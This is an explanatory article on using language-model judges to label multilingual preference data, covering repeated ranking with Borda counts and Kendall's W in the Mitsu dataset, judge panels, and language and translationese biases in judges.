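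Direct ranking had the strongest position bias of the listwise formats that Wang and colleagues tried, meaning that a response's place in the list affected its rank. Shuffling the list stops any one generator from always benefiting, but each label still depends on the order the judge saw. To reduce that dependence, the developer has to show the judge the same responses in several orders and combine the results.

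### How Devine ranked the responses in Mitsu

For Mitsu, Devine generated responses with seven models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Cohere's Command R and Command R+, two Qwen 1.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Starling 7B Beta. Devine chose them because each could write at least some text in several languages. All seven gave complete responses to 2,762 of the 2,996 prompts.

GPT-4 then ranked the responses using instructions that Devine adapted from Nectar. It had to judge whether each response was relevant, truthful, accurate and detailed enough, and whether it was creative or factual as the prompt required. Devine added a criterion for whether the response was natural and fluent in the language the user would expect. Without it, a correct English answer to a Turkish question might have ranked near the top.

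The judge wrote fewer than 40 words on the merits and faults of each response and then gave a ranking such as B > A = C, where the equals sign marks a tie. Devine shuffled the responses before each call and told GPT-4 to discuss them in a random order, so that no response would regularly benefit from being listed or discussed first.

Devine repeated the ranking five times for each prompt, as many as the budget allowed, with new random orders each time. The five rounds took 13,810 calls, whereas a single round of pairwise comparisons in both orders would have taken 116,004. Removing unusable rankings left 2,714 prompts.

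The five rankings often disagreed. Only 8.4 percent of top responses came top all five times, and only 20.2 percent of bottom responses came bottom all five times. If every prompt were equally hard and the rankings were independent, these figures would mean that the top response came top in about 61 percent of single rankings (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.084) and the bottom response came bottom in about 73 percent. So if a developer built a dataset from one ranking per prompt and then ran the judge again, the chosen response would often change.

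Devine attributes the disagreement to many responses being about equally good. If three models answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi", the first answer is clearly best. If all three name Paris and differ only in wording, people would also struggle to agree on an order. Training on a pair of such responses teaches the policy to prefer one good answer over another for no clear reason. Devine therefore expected a policy to learn more from the prompts on which the rankings agreed.

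### Borda count and Kendall's W

Devine turned five rankings into one preference pair using the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position and adds them up. With three responses, first place can earn 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The response with the most points became the chosen one and the response with the fewest the rejected one, with ties broken at random.

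Suppose four of the five rankings order three responses A, B, C, and the fifth orders them B, A, C. Response A has four first places and one second place, so it gets 9 points. B gets 6 and C gets 0, so A is the chosen response and C is the rejected one.

Now suppose the five rankings are A-B-C, A-C-B, B-A-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The judge has given five different orders, but the Borda count still gives A 6 points, B 5 and C 4. The dataset would again record A as chosen and C as rejected, and training would treat this pair like the first one.

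Kendall's W separates the two cases. It adds up the ranks each response received and measures how far apart the sums are:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rankings and $n$ is the number of responses. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each response's rank sum and the average rank sum. If all the rankings are identical, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the rankings cancel out so that all the rank sums are equal, $W$ is 0.

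| | Rank sums for A, B, C | Borda points | $S$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rankings agree | 6, 9, 15 | 9, 6, 0 | 16 + 1 + 25 = 42 | 504 / 600 = 0.84 |
| All five differ | 9, 10, 11 | 6, 5, 4 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 24 / 600 = 0.04 |

The average W for $m$ random rankings is $1/m$. For five rankings that is 0.2, so a W of 0.25 shows little more agreement than chance would produce.

W needs a correction for ties. Tied responses each get the average of the places they occupy, so two responses tied for second and third both get rank 2.5. This brings the rank sums closer together and lowers W even when the rankings agree perfectly. If all five rankings are A > B = C, the rank sums are 5, 12.5 and 12.5, and the uncorrected formula gives W = 0.75. The correction subtracts $m\sum(t^3-t)$ from the denominator, where $t$ is the number of responses in each tied group and the sum covers all the rankings.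 In the example, this reduces the denominator from 600 to 450 and raises W to 1. Mitsu's instructions allowed ties, but Devine does not mention a correction. If the calculation left it out, the filter would have been slightly biased against prompts with several equally good responses.

Checking the calculation on a small example before filtering a dataset can catch errors. An example in Devine's paper shows three rankings of four responses, B-C-A-D twice and B-A-C-D once, and gives W as 0.644, but the formula gives 0.91. The printed value comes from numbering the letters A to D and adding up the numbers at each position in the rankings, instead of adding up each response's ranks. If the same error affected the scores for the whole dataset, the filter would have kept a somewhat different set of prompts.

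In each ranking of Mitsu's seven responses, Devine gave 7 points for first place, down to 1 for last, so a response's total over five rankings can range from 5 to 35. GPT-4's responses averaged 26.8, Command R+'s 21.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 15.9. GPT-4 supplied more of the chosen responses than any other model, but fewer than half of them. Starling and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the vast majority of the rejected ones.

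### Training on the most consistent rankings

Devine sorted the prompts by W and used ORPO to train separate copies of the same policy on all of them and on the most consistent 75, 50 and 25 percent. For comparison, Devine trained another copy on a random half of the data. The policy was Suzume 8B, Devine's multilingual version of Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each model's answers to MT-Bench out of 10 in six languages.

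| Language | Before | All 2,714 | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.11 | 7.65 | 7.77 | 7.74 | 7.44 | 7.41 |
| English | 7.73 | 7.98 | 7.94 | 7.98 | 8.22 | 7.72 |
| French | 7.66 | 7.84 | 7.46 | 7.78 | 7.81 | 7.51 |
| German | 7.26 | 7.28 | 7.64 | 7.70 | 7.71 | 7.03 |
| Japanese | 6.56 | 7.20 | 7.12 | 7.34 | 7.04 | 6.82 |
| Russian | 8.19 | 8.30 | 8.74 | 8.94 | 8.81 | 8.32 |
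| Mean | 7.42 | 7.71 | 7.78 | 7.91 | 7.84 | 7.47 |

The comparison with the random half is the best evidence for the filter, because both models were trained on about the same number of examples. The model trained on the consistent half did better in all six languages, by 0.44 on average. Training on the random half hardly improved the original model.

The advantage over the full dataset is smaller, at 0.20. The consistent half scored higher in four languages, the same in English and lower in French. Most of the average gain came from German and Russian. The Russian score is based on fewer questions because Devine had no Russian reference answers for mathematics, coding and reasoning.

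To test whether the rankings were needed, Devine also trained a model on pairs in which GPT-4's response was always chosen and GPT-3.5 Turbo's always rejected, because these two had the highest and lowest average Borda counts. This model averaged 7.57, compared with 7.71 for the model trained on all the ranked pairs. Ranking the responses to each prompt therefore seems to have worked better than always preferring the generator that is usually better, although the ranked pairs also drew on more generators.

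The results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, are much harder to explain. Devine compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong answers in 12 languages:

| Before | All | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.4 | 53.5 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

Training on all the data lowered the score by almost 13 points. Training on the top 75 percent recovered those points, but the score fell by 6 again with the top 50 percent and was highest with the top 25 percent. If label quality had a steady effect, the scores would not rise and fall like this. In Russian, the model with the best chat score got 57.3 percent on Belebele, while the original model got 71.6. Devine trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain these results. If so, they may have affected the chat scores too.

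### The filter changes the mix of languages

Devine applied a single cut-off to all the prompts, and prompts in some languages passed it far more often than prompts in others. The table shows Devine's counts for ten of the 62 languages.

| Language | All prompts | Top 50% | Top 25% | Share in the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 86 | 56 | 39 | 45% |
| Hebrew | 85 | 53 | 37 | 44% |
| Thai | 69 | 42 | 29 | 42% |
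| Greek | 78 | 57 | 32 | 41% |
| Turkish | 91 | 48 | 31 | 34% |
| Japanese | 90 | 51 | 22 | 24% |
| English | 97 | 42 | 16 | 16% |
| Chinese | 95 | 41 | 15 | 16% |
| Spanish | 94 | 27 | 14 | 15% |
| French | 94 | 39 | 12 | 13% |

The full dataset has more English prompts than Vietnamese ones, but the top quarter has fewer than half as many English prompts as Vietnamese. This is probably because the generators differed more in Vietnamese, where a response with broken grammar, or one written in English, is easy to rank last. All seven generators write fluently in English, so the judge has to rank their responses on smaller differences and does so less consistently.

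This shift probably doesn't explain the better chat scores. The six languages in the chat test make up 21 percent of the full dataset and 19 percent of the consistent half, so the filtered model was trained on slightly fewer examples in those languages than a random half would normally contain.

The filter can remove every prompt in the languages with the fewest prompts. The top half has no prompts in eight of the 62 languages, and the top quarter has none in 13, including Urdu, Marathi, Tamil and Macedonian. A developer could instead keep the most consistent half within each language, which would preserve the balance between languages. This wouldn't help a language with only one prompt, because the filter would have to either keep that prompt or remove the language.

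### Does agreement mean the label is right?

Devine's result fits the idea that inconsistent labels are bad labels, but the filter may instead have worked by finding prompts on which the responses differed a lot. A developer could look for such prompts more cheaply, for example by pairing a strong generator with a weak one or by keeping pairs with a large gap in a reward model's scores. Devine's run with only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is a rough version of the first approach, and it did worse. Nobody has compared the reward-model approach with repeated ranking on this dataset.

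A judge can also be consistently wrong. If GPT-4 always preferred a formal style that Japanese users find stiff, its rankings would agree and the filter would keep them. Comparing the consistent half with a random half doesn't remove this problem. The consistent half contains GPT-4's clearest preferences, so a policy trained on it should learn those preferences better. GPT-4 Turbo, the closely related model that scored the results, should then give that policy higher scores whether or not people agree. Devine had no human evaluation to show whether higher scores reflected better responses or only a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

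W is also an imprecise measure of a preference pair's reliability, because it covers all seven responses while training uses only two. If a judge always puts the same response first and the same one last but shuffles the other five evenly, the pair is stable, yet W is only 0.64. If instead only the top two responses swap places, in two of the five rankings, W is 0.98. Both pairs are equally reliable, since the chosen response always ranks above the rejected one, but the second is much more likely to pass the filter. Devine suggests comparing only the top and bottom responses, which would be simpler. A developer could count how many of the five rankings put the chosen response above the rejected one and keep the pair if all five do.

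The full-dataset model in this experiment already benefited from five rankings per prompt, because Devine used them all to calculate the Borda counts. Devine did not train a model on single rankings, which is the usual practice. For the same number of judge calls, Devine could have ranked about 13,800 prompts once each, though that would also have required five times as many responses. The full dataset beat the random half by 0.24, so more data did help. For English or Chinese, where Tagengo has thousands more prompts, ranking more of them once might have worked better. Urdu had no more prompts to rank, so repeating the judgment was the only way to spend more on labels.

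### Repeated judging with newer models

Later studies confirm that judges' verdicts vary when the same comparison is repeated, but how often depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The responses were closely matched, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4 and 6 percent for the two judges, because a minority of hard pairs produced most of the disagreement. On average, it took a majority vote over 11 verdicts to match the majority of all 50 with 95 percent probability, which suggests that Devine's five rankings were too few for the closest cases.

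Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested. Repeating one prompt many times would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

A stronger judge with a clearer task is much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether AI agents had honestly reported that their work was incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times from identical input and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1 percent of cases. Choosing among three categories is easier to repeat than ranking seven responses, so this result doesn't show that current models would rank Mitsu's responses consistently.

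Changing the order of the responses between repetitions appears to matter more than the number of repetitions. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked two judges to find the most factually reliable of four responses to each of 300 English prompts. They showed each judge the responses in seven different orders and combined the results into a final score. Half of the score came from the judge's average rating, a quarter from a Borda count, a fifth from how often the response ranked first, and the rest from whether the response expressed suitable uncertainty.

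| Judge | One order | Seven orders | Prompts improved | Prompts made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 91.3% | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 89.7% | 17 | 7 |

The gain for Claude could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.064). Huang and colleagues ran the procedure three times and averaged the results, so each prompt needed 21 calls. Repeating the same order instead of changing it gave no reliable gain. GPT-5.4 had most of its improvement after three orders, so three would be a sensible starting point for a developer with a limited budget.

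How much shuffling helps depends on how biased the judge is. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that swapping the two responses reversed 55.4 percent of verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so these judges often responded to position more than content. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on the order of the score options in a judge's instructions. Balancing that order clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and never clearly reduced it.

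When a pair's verdict reverses, the developer can discard the pair or combine the two judgments. Wang and colleagues found that combining them can recover useful information. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose either response or call a tie, its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7 percent if they combined the verdicts from each order, and 73.1 percent if they averaged the probabilities from both orders before taking a single verdict. A judge may favour the first position slightly in one order and strongly in the other, and the difference indicates which response it prefers.

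A more consistent ranking isn't always better. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) studied models that rank products or films for recommendation and found that greater consistency across different input orders did not always mean better recommendations.

### Panels of different judges

Running one judge repeatedly can only average out that judge's own variation. Devine suggested adding rankings from other models, such as Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the hope that their biases would differ. Developers already mix judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes labelling preference pairs with models from many companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Each model first saw up to eight labelled examples.

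Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of English sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

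$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if the errors are identical they are worth one. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Five would be worth about 2.0, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed 2.6.

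The result was similar for preference labels. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. Their majority verdict was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge. More elaborate vote weighting did little to close the gap.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tried a much larger panel of 32 judges on similar tasks and still got only about two effective votes. They had more success when they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two whose errors overlapped with the others'. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth on individual accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd.

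Other comparisons also found that a panel can do worse than a single judge. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of several judges scored 0.58 on one task, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.65 for a weighted average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments about advertising in chat responses, reports that a majority vote of eight judges did worse than one eight-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

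A developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The best judge varied by task in *Who Judges the Judge?*, and it may vary by language too. Without human labels, a panel still limits the damage from choosing a poor judge. Its membership matters because judges tend to favour responses from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel from an even balance of families altered 18.5 percent of its verdicts. A panel for a dataset like Mitsu would ideally exclude the families that generated the responses, or at least balance them.

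These panel experiments used English. In a language that most models handle badly, the judges might make more varied mistakes, which would make a panel more useful, or they might all share the preferences they learned from English. A few hundred human labels in one low-resource language would be enough for a first estimate.

### Filtering by agreement between judges

Disagreement between judges can be used to filter pairs, just as disagreement between repeated rankings can. The simplest version runs one judge twice on each pair and keeps the pair only if both verdicts match. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), this kept 307 of 382 pairs. A very small model trained on 89 of them had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties against its original version on held-out prompts. The experiment did not include training on all the pairs for comparison, so it shows that the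 labels were useful but not that the filter improved them.

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with better controls. They generated 54,236 English responses with Mistral 7B and had three copies of Qwen3 8B score each one from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. A fourth copy subtracted up to 0.15 points for errors in reasoning or fact. They labelled a response good if all three scores were at least 7 and bad if all three were at most 4, and discarded responses whose scores varied too much. Only 1,871 responses (3.45 percent) passed. Yao and colleagues then trained the policy with KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

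| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 7.41 |
| Random selection | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Highest scores for helpfulness only | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| All three scores agree, no deduction for errors | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| All three scores agree, with the deduction | 1,871 | 7.50 |

The full filter did best. Filtering by agreement between the three scores raised the result from 7.10 to 7.24, and the small deduction for errors raised it by a further 0.26, although the two sets differ in size by only 172 responses. It is hard to see why such a small change would matter more than agreement. The three scores measured different qualities, so agreement means that a response was good or bad on all three, not that several judges independently reached the same verdict. Each figure for a trained model is an average over four training runs.

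The benefit did not appear in every setting. When Yao and colleagues turned the filtered responses into 742 preference pairs and trained with DPO, the model scored 7.35, slightly below the original. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.85 before training on the filtered data and 7.80 after. Mistral's mathematics score also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness score penalized long derivations. Replacing the Qwen judge with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini changed more than a quarter of the selected responses but barely affected the results.

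Even unanimous judges can be wrong. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

Strict filters also require a large supply of responses. Yao and colleagues used 13.8 hours of GPU time, including 0.6 hours for training. A developer would have to repeat the work for each new policy because the responses come from that policy. At their acceptance rate, 100 prompts in one language, with four responses to each, would leave about 14 responses after filtering.

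## Biases that repetition does not remove

Repeated judging removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a judge compares two Swahili responses five times, independently. If it picks the worse response 20 percent of the time, the majority verdict is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If a bias makes it pick the worse response 60 percent of the time, the majority verdict is wrong about 68 percent of the time. A consistency filter that keeps only unanimous verdicts makes this worse, because when the biased judge's five verdicts agree, they are wrong 88 percent of the time (0.6⁵ against 0.4⁵).

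A developer can average out a bias only by varying whatever triggers it. Showing the responses in both orders averages out position bias. But repeated judging doesn't remove biases triggered by a response's language, the model that generated it or any machine translation it went through, because these stay the same each time.

### Preference for English

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for language bias in seven judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B. They used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English with professional translations into 14 other languages. After cleaning, they had 11,478 questions in each language. For each question, the judge saw the correct answer and one wrong answer and replied with the number of the better one. They told it to ignore the language of the answers.

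When the question and both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller of two Qwen3 judges were close to guessing in those last two languages. The amount of training text can't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. The accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. A judge that is reliable on translated mathematics problems may therefore be much less reliable on questions about society.

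Zhou, Luo and colleagues separated the influence of the question from that of the answers by translating one and leaving the other in English. The question effect is the accuracy a judge loses when only the question is translated, and the answer effect is the accuracy it loses when only the answers are. If a judge scores 85 percent entirely in English, 80 percent with a Swahili question and 65 percent with Swahili answers, the question effect is 5 points and the answer effect is 20. The answer effect was larger for most judges and languages. However, the paper's formulas swap the two effects, so this finding holds only if the mistake is confined to the printed formulas.

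In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other in the target language. This gives four settings, shown here with invented accuracies for Swahili:

| Question | English answer is correct | Swahili answer is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Swahili | 84% | 62% | 22 |

The answer effect is the average of the differences within the two rows, or 26 points. The question effect is the average of the differences between the rows, 90 − 84 and 60 − 62, or 2 points. A judge with no language preference would have an answer effect of zero. The 30-point difference in the first row means the judge chose the English answer 65 percent of the time, although it was correct only half the time.

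The answer effects were mostly positive, meaning that the judges tended to choose English answers whether or not they were correct. Nearly all the judges did so when the question was in English. When the question was in the target language, Aya Expanse almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred answers in the target language. For Portuguese and French, every judge did better when the question was in the target language than when it was in English.

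These tests differ from labelling chat responses. A judge needs to know the answer to an exam question, so poor accuracy in Yoruba may come from gaps in its knowledge or poor reading of Yoruba as well as from bias. In chat, both responses may be correct and differ only in tone or detail. Someone who asks in Swahili also usually wants an answer in Swahili, so M-Prometheus's preference would often be an advantage in labelling, even though it counts as a bias in these tests.

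Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found no general preference for English when judges could call a tie. Yin took 419 English comparisons in which one response clearly followed the instruction better and had GPT-4.1 Mini translate them into Chinese. In one test, four judges compared the better response with its own Chinese translation:

| Judge | Tie | Preferred Chinese | Preferred English |
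|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |

The two studies may not conflict. Zhou, Luo and colleagues made the judge choose, so even a slight preference could decide its answer when it was uncertain. Yin tested only Chinese, which has abundant training data, so the result may not apply to Yoruba.

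The judges were still less reliable in Chinese. When the whole comparison was in Chinese instead of English, between 11.1 and 14.4 percent of verdicts changed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and 14.1 percent of verdicts changed between right and wrong, which means that about 9.3 percent went from right to wrong and 4.8 percent from wrong to right. Much of the change was therefore instability in both directions, in addition to a smaller systematic loss of accuracy.

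The only remedy tested in these experiments was telling the judge to ignore language, and it did not remove the preference. In a preference dataset, the developer can avoid most mixed-language comparisons by checking the language of each response before the judge sees it. If the prompt is in Swahili and one response is in English for no good reason, a simple rule can mark the English one as rejected. The judge then compares only responses in the same language, although this doesn't make it better at reading Swahili.

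### Does unfamiliar text explain the preference?

Judges may favour English simply because they find it more predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$, given everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Earlier research found that judges favour low-perplexity text, which may also be why they favour their own writing.

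Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity explains the language bias. An exam answer can have a high perplexity just because the judge would have worded it differently, so they first had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style. They then measured the perplexity of only the words that made the answer right or wrong. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was between −0.3 and −0.4. It tended to prefer the more predictable answer, but perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its preferences.

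They then fitted two statistical models to the preferences, one using only the perplexity difference and one also using the language of the answers. Adding the language improved the fit most for languages with little data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. At the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus also favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

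Predictability explains part of the preference, but how much it leaves unexplained is uncertain. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand, and errors in them would make perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages because models split words into tokens differently in each one. Some of the apparent effect of language may be a correction for these differences in tokenization.

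### Higher scores in languages with less data

A judge can rank responses correctly within each language and still score some languages more generously than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four LLM judges and four reward models score the same responses, one at a time, in 23 languages. The LLM judges' average scores differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores. Newer judges showed the same pattern. On safety prompts, the highest and lowest language averages were 0.63 points apart for GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.28 for Qwen3 32B.

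This bias affects filters that use a fixed score, but not the ranking of two responses in the same language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set a single cut-off at the middle of each reward model's scores. On safety prompts, one Skywork reward model picked the better response 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian, but only 23 percent of the English responses scored above the cut-off, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. One poor response scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Filtering at that cut-off would discard most of the English data and keep most of the Ukrainian, including some bad answers.

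The finding seems to contradict earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores in low-resource languages. Some of the difference may come from which responses were judged. Fu and Liu's judges saw only correct reference answers, while the judges here saw both good and bad responses. Son and colleagues found that in languages with less data, good responses score lower and bad ones score higher. If the bad ones gain more than the good ones lose, the average rises. The translations may also contribute. Gureja and colleagues, who built M-RewardBench, used Google Translate, although Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work. The high scores in Hindi were therefore given to machine-translated text, and judges may be lenient towards it.

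The evaluators tended to give higher scores to texts they were less certain about, but uncertainty again explained only part of the difference between languages. This tendency is the opposite of the preference for predictable answers in the previous experiment. Unfamiliarity with a language can apparently raise the score a model gives a single response in that language, but make the model less likely to prefer that response over an English one.

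The practical remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each language, for example by keeping the top-scoring half of the data in each. This is easy when a dataset records the language of every prompt. It equalizes the share of data kept in each language but does not make the scores more accurate.

### Preference for machine-translated text

A judge might also favour machine translations over text that people wrote in the same language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, call this translationese bias. They tested it in 30 languages, ten each with large, medium and small amounts of data, using 200 items per language from the reading test Belebele. For each item, the judge compared the human version with a version that the translation model NLLB had translated into another language and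 back. The two had to be within 5 percent of each other in length. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted:

$$S = \frac{\text{consistent verdicts for the machine version}}{\text{all consistent verdicts}}$$

$S$ is the severity of the bias. Suppose the judge gives consistent verdicts on 150 of the 200 items, and prefers the machine version on 60 of those and the human version on the other 90. The severity is 60 / 150, or 40 percent. The calculation excludes the 50 inconsistent items, so a judge that decides mostly by position can have the same severity based on far fewer verdicts.

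GPT-4o showed the bias across the whole range of languages, most severely in those with the least data. A second version of the test added a factual or logical error to the machine text. In this version, the team tested the Qwen3 model that it later used as its own judge on Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers. The average severity of the model's bias was 9.1 percent in high-resource languages and 27.2 percent in low-resource ones. Severity was 4.5 percent in English, 33.8 percent in Zulu and 47.2 percent in Yoruba.

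The rise in severity from English to Yoruba may come largely from the judges' weaker reading of Yoruba rather than a preference for translated text. A judge that could read no Yoruba, but picked an answer at random and repeated that choice every time, would have a severity of 50 percent. Only a severity above 50 percent would show that a judge prefers the machine version overall, and no language reached that level in the tests with added errors.

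The human text in the comparison is also partly translated. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses passages from English websites, with questions and answers also written in English. People then translated everything into the other languages. The translators had to match the wording of questions and passages closely, which the paper acknowledges could increase translationese. So outside English, the Belebele test compares a human translation from English with a machine's reworking of it. It can't show how a judge would treat an answer that a Zulu speaker composed in Zulu.

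In some pairs, the judge may be reacting to an odd level of formality rather than to traces of English. In one published Chinese example, the human answer says that oil "是" (is) an important source of fat, while the machine answer uses the literary "乃" instead. Translation from English doesn't usually produce such old-fashioned Chinese.

Dang and colleagues' reward model, which seems to show the opposite bias, ranked translated responses lower 91 percent of the time. The Aya judge's average severity of 9 percent for high-resource languages means that it also rejected the machine version 91 percent of the time. In both cases there were other reasons for the rejections, because Dang and colleagues' translated responses mostly came from a weaker generator and the machine versions in the Aya test contained errors. Neither figure shows how a judge would choose between a native and a translated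 answer of equal quality, which is what a developer most needs to know.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that judges are poor at recognizing natural writing. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Native or near-native speakers compared each pair on five criteria and could call a tie. The judges' agreement with these speakers was measured by macro-F1, which weights the three possible answers equally and has a maximum of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve judges overall, scored 58.5 on relevance but only 40.2 on naturalness. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 26.8 on naturalness.

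The human judgments used as the standard also varied by language. Annotators called a tie on naturalness in 2.5 percent of Hindi pairs and 95.1 percent of French ones. The responses in most French pairs may have been equally natural, or the Hindi and French annotators may have understood the criterion differently.

### Two proposed causes and the DIBJudge remedy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose that judges mistake two properties of machine translations for quality, one of which is closeness to English. Language models represent text internally as lists of numbers, and models trained mostly on English tend to represent other languages similarly to English. The team measured how similar the representations of the human and machine versions were to the average for English text. The judges chose the machine version more often when its representation was closer to that average than the human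 version's was.

The other property is predictability. The team gave a model the English translation of a text and measured its average surprise per token when predicting the original. They then divided the surprise for the machine version by the surprise for the human one. If these are 1.8 and 2.4, the ratio is 0.75 and the machine version is more predictable. The ratio tended to be lower when the judge preferred the machine version.

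Both findings are correlations, and the team acknowledges that it can't trace the bias to particular training data. The evidence on closeness to English is also inconsistent. The main text reports a negative correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in closeness, and an appendix reports a positive one.

To reduce the bias, they built DIBJudge, an LLM judge that learns to separate these two properties from the information it needs for a verdict. Training works as follows:

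1. A small model turns the text into two internal representations.
2. The judge learns to give the correct verdict from the first representation, and a penalty limits how much information that representation carries.
3. The second representation learns to predict the two suspect properties.
4. A further penalty discourages the two representations from varying together.

After training, the judge uses only the first representation. The complete loss is a weighted sum of these aims:

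$$\text{total loss} = V + \beta C + \gamma B + \lambda D$$

$V$ is small when the verdicts are right. $C$ limits the information in the first representation, $B$ trains the second representation to capture the suspect properties, and $D$ keeps the two representations separate. The weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms.

DIBJudge uses the same training data as mR3 and starts from Qwen3 models. The eight-billion-parameter version reached 91.4 percent on M-RewardBench and 87.5 percent on MM-Eval, compared with 88.6 and 85.3 percent for mR3 at the same size. The table shows severity in the tests with added errors for a judge with ordinary fine-tuning and for DIBJudge. XL-Sum is a collection of news summaries.

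| Test | Amount of data in the language | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | High | 7.4% | 1.2% | 84% |
| Belebele | Medium | 8.5% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Belebele | Low | 11.7% | 9.7% | 17% |
| Aya | High | 10.3% | 4.3% | 58% |
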